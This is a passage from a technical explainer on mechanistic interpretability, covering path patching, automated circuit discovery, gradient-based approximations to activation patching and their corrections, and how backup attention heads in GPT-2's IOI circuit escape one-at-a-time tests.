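Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

The researchers attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are. In the agreement task, only one word changes, from singular to plural. But the greater-than prompts also differ very little, since the corrupted version only changes the last two digits of a year to 01. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide. The formula depends on how far the activations move and how the later layers respond. The correlations also count every head equally. Many heads have effects close to zero in both directions, and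 their order means little, so a correlation of 0.15 may overstate the disagreement about the heads that matter.

High agreement doesn't make a pair of prompts better, either, because choosing similar prompts reduces the interaction partly by hiding the mechanism. If the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, one name still occurs twice, so the heads that detect the repetition have little change to respond to. With these prompts, noising would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26. One of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

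This also affects how researchers test circuit-discovery methods. Many benchmarks use Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, so that researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in one benchmark collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching changed the output.

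This is because Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can interact with its bypass only if some operation combines the component's output with something else that changes with the prompt. Trained networks don't separate variables this way, so a method that tests components one at a time may do well on compiled programs and still miss much of a trained model's circuit.

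### Patching a path

Patching a component affects every later component that reads from it. Path patching restricts the change to chosen paths. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and amplifies or cancels its signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second case.

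Wang and colleagues introduced the method for their work on the IOI circuit. To measure how a head affects a later component, the receiver, they first save the activations from both prompts, and then:

1. Run the clean prompt with the head at its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values. The MLP layers and normalisation are free to respond.
2. Record the activation that the receiver would have in this run.
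3. Run the clean prompt again with only the receiver changed to the recorded value, and measure the change in logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route through any of them. Routes through MLP layers remain open, so a connection treated as direct here may still pass through several MLP layers.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method to any set of routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, that each add their output to a running stream. Its output is f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input occurs four times in this expression, once for each route, so they give each occurrence its own copy:

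output = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀.

Setting x₃ to a counterfactual input and leaving the other three copies unchanged tests the claim that the route through both layers doesn't matter. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

The expression also shows where routes can interact. The copies x₀ and x₁ enter the output through separate terms, but x₂ and x₃ combine inside f1. With noising, if f1 acts as an AND gate on the two signals, the separate path effects add up to twice the joint effect, and if it acts as an OR gate, each separate effect is zero. Freezing the other routes therefore leaves the interactions in place and only fixes the context in which the researcher measures the path. With noising, that context is the clean run.

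Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid part of this problem by replacing all the supposedly unimportant routes at once and reporting how much of the original behaviour the remaining routes explain. In one experiment, they tested the standard account of how induction heads work in a small two-layer transformer. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

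Restricting only the heads' queries, keys or values to the routes in the standard account explained 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1% of the heads' effect, respectively. Restricting all three together explained 28.2%. The unexplained shares from the separate restrictions add up to 134%, but the joint restriction left 72% unexplained. Interactions may cause some of this gap, but the measure averages absolute changes in the model's loss, so errors in opposite directions could also cancel when the restrictions are combined. Adding more routes, such as ones that let the heads match several preceding tokens, eventually raised the explained share to 73.5%.

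A high score doesn't rule out redundancy, because the test only measures whether the chosen routes are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. If the voters are five routes and a hypothesis includes three of them, it explains the output perfectly, even though the other two do the same job. On the prompts with numbers and a hyphen, 8 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were enough to recover 98.0% of the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the other 136 play no part in it.

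### Searching for circuits one edge at a time

Automated methods look for circuits by applying the same test to every connection, or edge, between components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced a widely used method called ACDC. ACDC starts at the output and replaces the value of one incoming edge at a time with its corrupted value. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise ACDC keeps the edge and later tests the edges into the component it comes from.

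This procedure keeps both edges of an AND gate. With an OR gate, it removes the first edge it tests, because the second is still intact, and then has to keep the second, so which edge survives depends only on the order of testing. Methods that use gradients to estimate each edge's effect leave all the other edges clean, so with noising they tend to miss both edges of an OR gate.

A circuit needs only one of two OR edges to be faithful, since it can reproduce the model's output without the other. But a circuit that leaves one out is incomplete. If a researcher removes that circuit from the model to check that the behaviour disappears, the omitted edge is still in the model and can keep the behaviour going.

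Chen and colleagues propose searching for edges by both noising and denoising, then comparing the results. Edges found only by noising are AND edges, those found only by denoising are OR edges, and those found by both are ADDER edges, which contribute independently, as in the sum game.

They tested these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges that lead to the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The small effect of removing a single OR edge partly follows from the definition, because OR edges are ones that weren't found by noising. Comparing the damage from removing one edge and two is a better test, because the search didn't deliberately remove edges in pairs.

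The gates also match what researchers already knew about the heads. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same function, while AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needs one head that detects the repeated name and another that tracks the previous token.

Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found using both noising and denoising to circuits of the same size found using noising alone, on three tasks and with three search methods. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more, as expected if they contain more of the redundant edges. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Among IOI circuits of 1,000 edges found with ACDC, two noising circuits differed by about 22 more edges on average than two combined circuits. For a method that learns which edges to keep, the difference was about 90 edges.

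However, the combined circuits were generally no better at reproducing the model's output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage. The labels also depend on the two circuits having similar sizes. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, it leaves out many ADDER edges, which then look like AND edges. The researchers therefore assume that equal sizes give the best match.

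The method also limits each edge to one of three labels, although edges can interact to any degree. ADDER gates had the largest effects on the output, but their share of the edges depended on the search method. ACDC found about equal numbers of the three types, while the learned method found far more ADDER edges. We therefore can't use these proportions to determine how additive GPT-2 small is.

### The interaction as a diagnostic

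Vaidvanathan and colleagues advise researchers to measure the interaction and learn from it instead of trying to eliminate it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that such interactions can reveal real biological processes. One of their examples is the clownfish, which are all born male. One male in a group later becomes female, and she can only have offspring with a male. Neither the direct effect of the males nor the pure indirect effect through the female produces any offspring, so the whole effect is interaction, and an analysis that removed it would find that neither the males nor the female contributes anything.

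The measurement takes little compute. All components share one clean run and one corrupted run, and each component needs one noised run and one denoised run, so measuring every head in GPT-2 small takes 290 runs per pair of prompts. If a head's interaction is close to zero, its score is about the same in both contexts. A negative interaction suggests redundancy with the rest of the model, and a positive one suggests synergy. When interactions are large, rankings based on only one direction are likely to miss important components.

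But a researcher can't identify a head's partners from a single number. In the IOI circuit, heads that detect the repeated name and heads that push towards the wrong name both have positive interactions, even though they relate to the rest of the circuit in different ways. Interactions with different partners can also cancel. Suppose the output is the sum of two gates, (A AND B) + (A OR C). In the clean run, all three parts are present and the output is 2. Noising A lowers it to 1. In the corrupted run, all three are absent and the output is 0. Denoising A raises it to 1. Both directions give A a score of 1, so its interaction is zero, even though A is synergistic with B and redundant with C. To find this out, a researcher would have to patch A together with B, and A together with C.

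## When do gradient estimates of patching go wrong?

Exact activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which becomes impractical in large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one separately would take that many runs for a single pair of prompts.

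Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a straight-line approximation to activation patching. To estimate the effects of noising, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and save every activation.
2. Make one backward pass through the clean run. Training uses the same procedure to adjust a model's weights. Here it gives the gradient, or slope, of the output with respect to every activation.
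3. Multiply each component's change in activation by its gradient:

estimate(i) = [a(i, corrupted) − a(i, clean)] · g(i).

If a neuron's activation falls from 3 to 1 and the slope is 0.5, the estimate is −1. For denoising, the gradient comes from the corrupted run and the difference has the opposite sign.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, so Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up.

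The estimates are also additive by construction. For example, the estimate for an attention layer always equals the sum of the estimates for its heads. Nanda considers this an advantage because researchers can break any estimate into smaller parts, but acknowledges that the method neglects interactions. Nanda recommends exploring with attribution patching, then using exact patching on the most promising components.

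### Saturation

The slope at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. If only one attention score varies, its attention weight follows a sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose patching moves x from 6 to −2. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the estimated change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. The weight actually falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. Attribution patching would estimate almost no effect for a patch that moves most of the head's attention away from a token.

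The direction of patching matters here. Starting from −2, the slope is 0.105 and the estimated change is 0.84, close to the true 0.88.

Normalisation causes a similar problem for large activations. Suppose the residual stream is (1,0), the model divides it by its length, and the score is the first number of the result. Replacing the stream with (0,1) lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (1,0) is zero, so the estimated change is 0. Lengthening the vector doesn't change the normalised result, and a tiny sideways step barely changes the score.

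On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were close to the exact effects for individual heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. This is probably because replacing a whole stream changes much more than replacing one head's output.

### Own curvature and cross-terms

Two different errors can arise when a researcher uses these estimates to explain a group of components. The first comes from a component's own curvature, meaning that its slope changes as its own activation moves. Saturation is an example. The second comes from cross-terms, which measure how much one component's slope changes when another component moves. If we ignore higher-order terms, the effect of patching a group together is

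joint effect ≈ the sum of g(i) · δ(i) + ½ the sum of h(i,i) + the sum of h(i,j) over all pairs.

Here δ(i) is the change in component i's activation, h(i,i) is its own curvature along that change, and h(i,j) is the cross-term for components i and j. Attribution patching keeps only the first sum. Exact patching of single components also captures their own curvature, but not the cross-terms.

Attribution patching can be exact for single components but wrong for pairs, as in the AND and OR games, written as xy and x + y − xy. With x and y both 1 in the clean run, the slope for each component is 1 in AND and 0 in OR. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of −1 for each component in AND and 0 in OR, exactly matching noising. The two estimates add up to −2 in AND and 0 in OR, but patching both components changes the output by −1 in either game.

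The kind of error we see depends on how we divide the network into components. If we treat x and y in the AND game as one component, its estimated effect is −2 and its exact effect is −1, because the cross-term between x and y is now curvature within that component. This is another reason to expect worse estimates for a whole layer or residual stream than for a single head.

### Repairs for attention and cancellation

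Kramár and colleagues proposed the first systematic fixes, called AtP\*, in 2024. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched value, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them. In the sigmoid example, this gives the correct change in weight of −0.88. If the output has a slope of 3 with respect to that weight, the estimate becomes −2.6 instead of −0.06. This correction takes less compute for all queries and keys than two extra forward passes.

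The second repair addresses effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. To avoid missing such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 2.0, which raises the average, so the component no longer looks unimportant. The average is useful for finding components to test, but it isn't an accurate estimate of the total effect.

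A test of the cancellation repair used Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Of three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused its low estimate.

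Researchers can find overestimates by exactly patching the highest-ranked components. Underestimates are harder to catch because this check skips components that look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues look for them by patching random groups of the remaining components and comparing the results for groups with and without each component. This gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be, but it assumes that effects within a group roughly add up.

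### Estimating edges

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the method to the connections between components. The score for an edge from component u to component v is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient at v's input. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. On two of three tasks, edge attribution patching (EAP) recovered manually identified circuits better than ACDC did, even though ACDC tests edges by exact patching.

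The individual scores were much less accurate. For a small model completing Python documentation, a straight-line fit between the estimated and exact edge effects explained only 27% of the variation (R-squared 0.27). The line's slope was 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For the outliers they examined, the output followed a curve that started steeply and then flattened. This 2023 result covers one small model, so we can't infer from it how accurate the estimates are in current models.

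The choice of output measure can make EAP fail completely. KL divergence from the original output is at its minimum, zero, in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. EAP would then give every edge a score of zero, however important the edge is.

A later version, EAP-IG, handles curvature with integrated gradients between the clean and corrupted activations instead of the slope at one end. Integrating the sigmoid's slope from 6 to −2 gives the exact change of −0.88. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that EAP-IG moves all the components together, so its scores mix single effects with interactions. In the AND game, it gives each component half of the joint effect, or −1/2, although patching either one alone changes the output by −1.

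Integrated gradients can also move one head at a time, which excludes the cross-terms. With ten steps and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Exact patching would measure the same effects in 1,024 runs.

### Rules for products and normalisation

Another family of methods changes the backward pass, using relevance-based rules from a technique that passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. TransformerLRP treats the normalisation scale and the attention weights as constants, so it has the same limitation as attribution graphs with frozen attention. A rule by Achtibat and others instead divides the gradient of a product by the number of factors. Relevance patching, or RelP, estimates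 patching effects using propagation rules instead of ordinary gradients.

The gradient needs dividing because it counts a product once for each factor. In Edin and colleagues' example, an input X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero therefore lowers the product by 180. But the gradient is 120, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 3 × 120 = 360. Halving the gradient to 60 gives the correct drop of 180.

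However, halving is right only when the replacement is zero. If another prompt changes X from 3 to 2, the product falls from 180 to 80, a drop of 100. The ordinary estimate is 120, and halving it gives 60, which is further from the true drop. For small changes, the ordinary estimate is nearly exact, so halving it introduces an error of about 50%.

### Two interchangeable tokens

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), by Edin and colleagues, combines halving and a fixed normalisation scale with a new rule for attention. The rule deals with a form of redundancy that softmax creates. When one attention score falls, softmax moves the lost weight to other tokens. If those tokens carry the same information, the output stays the same.

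Suppose a head divides its attention among three tokens. The first two are interchangeable and have value 1, and the third has value 0.

| Scores suppressed | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

This is an OR gate. The gradient with respect to the score of token j is

s(j) × the sum over the other tokens k of s(k) × [g(j) − g(k)],

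where s(k) is the attention weight on token k and g(k) is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. Here the slopes are 1, 1 and 0. For the first token, the gradient is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0, because raising its weight takes an equal amount from its twin.

GIM recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which makes the weights more even. If they become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08, apart from a constant factor. Both interchangeable tokens now get credit. Edin and colleagues chose this rule by experiment because it approximated the effect of suppressing several scores together.

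The zero from ordinary attribution patching is correct as an estimate of a single patch, since suppressing either score alone has no effect. GIM instead aims to estimate what would happen if several components changed together. Edin and colleagues report that GIM outperformed earlier methods on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests whole circuits.

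The difference in goals probably explains why Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. A method can therefore be better for finding circuits but worse for predicting single patches, so the choice of method depends on the researcher's goal.

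### Correcting for a component's own curvature

Zhang and Wang study the error in single effects. They write the exact effect of patching one component as

exact effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. The first term is the attribution patching estimate and the second is the correction for own curvature. If H changes by at most L per unit of distance along the patch, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6.

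The matrix H can be very large, but the correction only needs the product Hδ. A second backward pass through the gradient calculation gives this Hessian-vector product without calculating H itself. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|.

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is reliable, and a score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into K steps and apply the correction at each one, which reduces the upper bound on the remainder by a factor of K².

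The sigmoid example shows why several steps may be necessary:

| Method | Estimated change from 6 to −2 |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.02 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.10 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.92 |
| Exact | −0.88 |

The reliability score is about 4, so it correctly flags the estimate. But a single correction recovers little of the effect, because at an input of 6 the sigmoid's curvature is almost as small as its slope.

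Zhang and Wang compared two quantities for MLP neurons to find out where the curvature comes from. Local curvature is the second derivative of the neuron's own non-linear function. Network curvature is the second derivative of the model's output with respect to the neuron's input, so it includes all later layers. Across three models, network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%. They conclude that most of the error comes from the response of the later network, which corrections to a single step can't fully capture.

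The comparison on Pythia-410M supports this conclusion. For neurons, the second-order correction reduced the error from 35.2% to 11.7%, while AtP\* reduced it only to 33.8% and GIM to 31.4%.

The reliability score was less successful. On the same model, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off. The score worked much better when the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects was excluded.

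### How much the correction helps

For attention heads, Zhang and Wang mainly report the average error on the five with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Some of their results are:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
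| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In an 8-billion-parameter model, the five-step correction reduced the error most on IOI, by 82%, but by only 8% on factual completion. A one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, because the patches were too large for a single step.

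The factual results are hard to explain by curvature alone. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps the error was still 41% on Gemma-2-2B and 64% on Pythia-410M. Either the output changes so sharply that ten steps are far too few, or the error has another source.

Better estimates also improved circuit recovery, though mostly for components near the cut-off. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th, which raised the overlap with the 20 most important heads from 95% to 100%. On the greater-than task, the overlap with the top five rose from 70.1% to 83.2%.

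These figures compare the estimates with exact patching of one component at a time. The MIB benchmark tests whole circuits. The multi-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both of its measures in five of six settings. In the sixth, IOI on Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG did better on both measures. More accurate estimates of single effects usually led to better circuits, but not always.

### Is exact patching cheaper after all?

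Zhang and Wang argue that the correction scales to large models because one Hessian-vector product can serve every component. The difficulty is that moving all the components together brings back the cross-terms. Component i's share of the result is then

½ h(i,i) + ½ the sum of h(i,j) over every other component j,

which isn't its own curvature. To isolate the own curvature exactly, one has to move each component separately, and that takes a product for each.

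Correcting gradient estimates can take longer than exact patching. In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 exact patches. The paper also compares methods on three MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. For factual completion, a four-step correction of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates took 132 seconds per layer and lowered the overall error from 1.83% to 1.76%. Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 53 seconds and left no error.

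The follow-up proposes a simpler correction based on exact patching. On a single prompt, many neurons' estimates are wrong in the same direction. The method patches a representative sample of 64 neurons exactly, finds the median error, and adds it to the estimates for the neurons it doesn't measure. Of the remaining neurons, it then patches the 192 with the largest estimates. This took 1.3 seconds per layer for factual completion and lowered the error to 1.23%. Across three tasks, the error was 17–26% lower than when patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same amount of time.

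The sample of neurons has to be representative. When the median came from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% for factual completion in two models, but increased it by 52% for IOI in one of them.

### The cost of the cross-terms

Even perfect estimates of single effects leave out the cross-terms, and Zhang and colleagues warn that low error on single components doesn't make a circuit faithful. To measure the size of the cross-terms for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on the IOI task, they took the square root of the sum of each head's squared cross-terms and divided it by the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152.

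Most of this increase comes from the number of partners, since a head has one own-curvature term but 1,151 cross-terms. Dividing each ratio by the square root of the number of other heads gives about 1.0 and 2.3, so a typical cross-term is roughly as large as a head's own curvature or somewhat larger. Cross-terms of opposite sign can cancel when many heads change together, so the ratios don't measure how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the individual effects.

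Zhang and Wang leave cross-terms out of their correction on the grounds that measuring them for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. The number of pairs does grow that quickly, reaching 662,976 for the heads of Qwen3-8B, but measuring them all may take only n products. Moving one head and differentiating with respect to all the others gives that head's cross-terms with every other head, so 1,152 products, one per head, would cover all the pairs. Each product takes as long as 15 exact patches, so the total time would equal that of about 17,000 patches, roughly a fortieth of the time needed to patch every pair.

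A table of second derivatives would still describe only small changes around the clean run. For the two interchangeable tokens, the second derivative with respect to both scores is −2 × s(1) × s(2) × s(3), where s(i) is the weight on token i. In the clean run s(3) is close to zero, so this derivative is too, even though suppressing both scores lowers the output from 1 to 0.

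## Why do one-at-a-time tests miss backup components?

Attention heads can stand in for one another, so a researcher who removes them one at a time may conclude that none matters. The best-documented case is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads only after removing a whole group of other heads.

### The IOI circuit

The prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit identifies the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and copies the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven groups:

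| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Signal the repetition by finding the word that followed the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last word | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
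| Name movers | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The last word | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last word | Help supply the name if the name movers are missing |

The name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors for many names through each head's output matrices and then the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

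The S-inhibition heads carry two signals to the name movers: which name occurred twice, and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs with one or both signals altered, and found that the logit difference was close to

2.31 × p + 0.99 × t.

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Similarly, t is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it points to an unrelated name and −1 if it points to the other name. The average error was 7% of the intact logit difference, so an additive account works well for these two signals.

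The two negative name movers push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

### Removing the name movers together

Most of the groups contain several heads with the same job, so the researchers suspected they had missed some copies. To check, they removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

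They then repeated the path patching in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed little before were now writing the right name to the output. The researchers chose eight of these that didn't belong to another group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Of the two negative name movers, one now pushed less against the right name and the other began to support it.

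Path patching found the name movers in the intact model because it holds the other heads fixed, so they can't compensate for the change. It missed most of the backup heads because they contribute very little when the model is intact.

A test of faithfulness doesn't reveal the omission either. The full circuit of 26 heads reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference, missing it by 0.46, while a smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers misses it by only 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which compares the circuit and the full model after the same heads are removed from both. The two stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a search for the sets that produced the largest differences found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this carefully studied circuit leaves out something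 that the model can use. These sets mixed heads from several groups and mostly had no obvious meaning.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

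They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a certain athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time and compared each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token before and after. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between the two responses shifted with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

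Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. They define self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect and the change in the output from ablating it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

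They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, measuring each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides the stream by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. In one head of a small model, the stream became shorter on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled replacements and on all of them with zeros. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation alone makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this as a rough indication. Separately, they give 30% as an upper figure for normalisation's share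 of all self-repair.

Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that had been cancelling the head's output. In their example, one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, leaving 0.3x. With x = 1, removing the first component lowers the logit by 0.3, because the second then has nothing to cancel. Removing the second raises the logit by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The joint damage of 0.3 is greater than the sum of the single effects, 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The pair therefore counts as redundant by this measure, even though the second component could never replace the first. So a positive interaction in damage doesn't prove that one component is a backup for the other.

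The neurons that make the repair also change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no last-layer neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A list of backup neurons from one set of prompts may therefore be of little use for another.

It isn't clear why a model would learn to survive damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness, but they call this a conjecture. Rushing and Nanda prefer the explanation that several heads can do the same task, and the first to do it also signals that it is done, so later heads stay inactive. As evidence, they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. But they also report, anecdotally, that other components don't seem to compensate for the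 loss of induction heads and previous-token heads.

### How much the backups hide

Gong and colleagues measured the redundancy in the IOI circuit by replacing heads' outputs with zeros. The intact logit difference was 2.57, and the table shows how far it fell:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
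| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Within each group, the single effects nearly add up to the joint effect. The interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the total damage. Removing only the three name movers together does not reveal the redundancy, because the result looks additive. The backups have to be removed too, which requires knowing which heads they are. Random sets of 11 heads were approximately additive.

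Removing the name movers took away their direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17. The backups therefore supplied only about half of the compensation. The negative name movers probably supplied some of the rest by pushing less against the right name, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

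### A dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find by examining each head separately in the intact model. Their proof uses a small example with a primary component and two candidates, b and n. Let q be 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is not, and let b and n both have an activation of 1. The model's output is

q + (1 − q) × b.

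This is the smooth OR function, and n doesn't appear in it. In the intact model q is 1, so the second term is zero whatever the value of b. The two candidates then match on every measurement:

- Both have an activation of 1.
- The slope of the output is zero for both.
- Ablating either one changes nothing.

Any score that uses only these quantities must rank b and n equally. Once the primary component is ablated, the output equals b, so ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

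The proof assumes a perfectly dormant backup, but real backups contribute a little in the intact model. It also covers only scores that treat each candidate separately. A method that compares the activity of different heads could still distinguish b from n.

### Conditional co-ablation

The solution that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, follows directly from the example. A researcher supplies a set P of primary heads. The method ablates each remaining head u twice, once in the intact model and once with P already removed, and calculates

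growth(u) = E(u, with P removed) − E(u, with P intact).

E measures how much ablating u changes the whole output distribution. It is the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities and averaged over prompts. If ablating u adds the same number to every logit, E is 0, as it should be, because such a shift doesn't change the softmax output.

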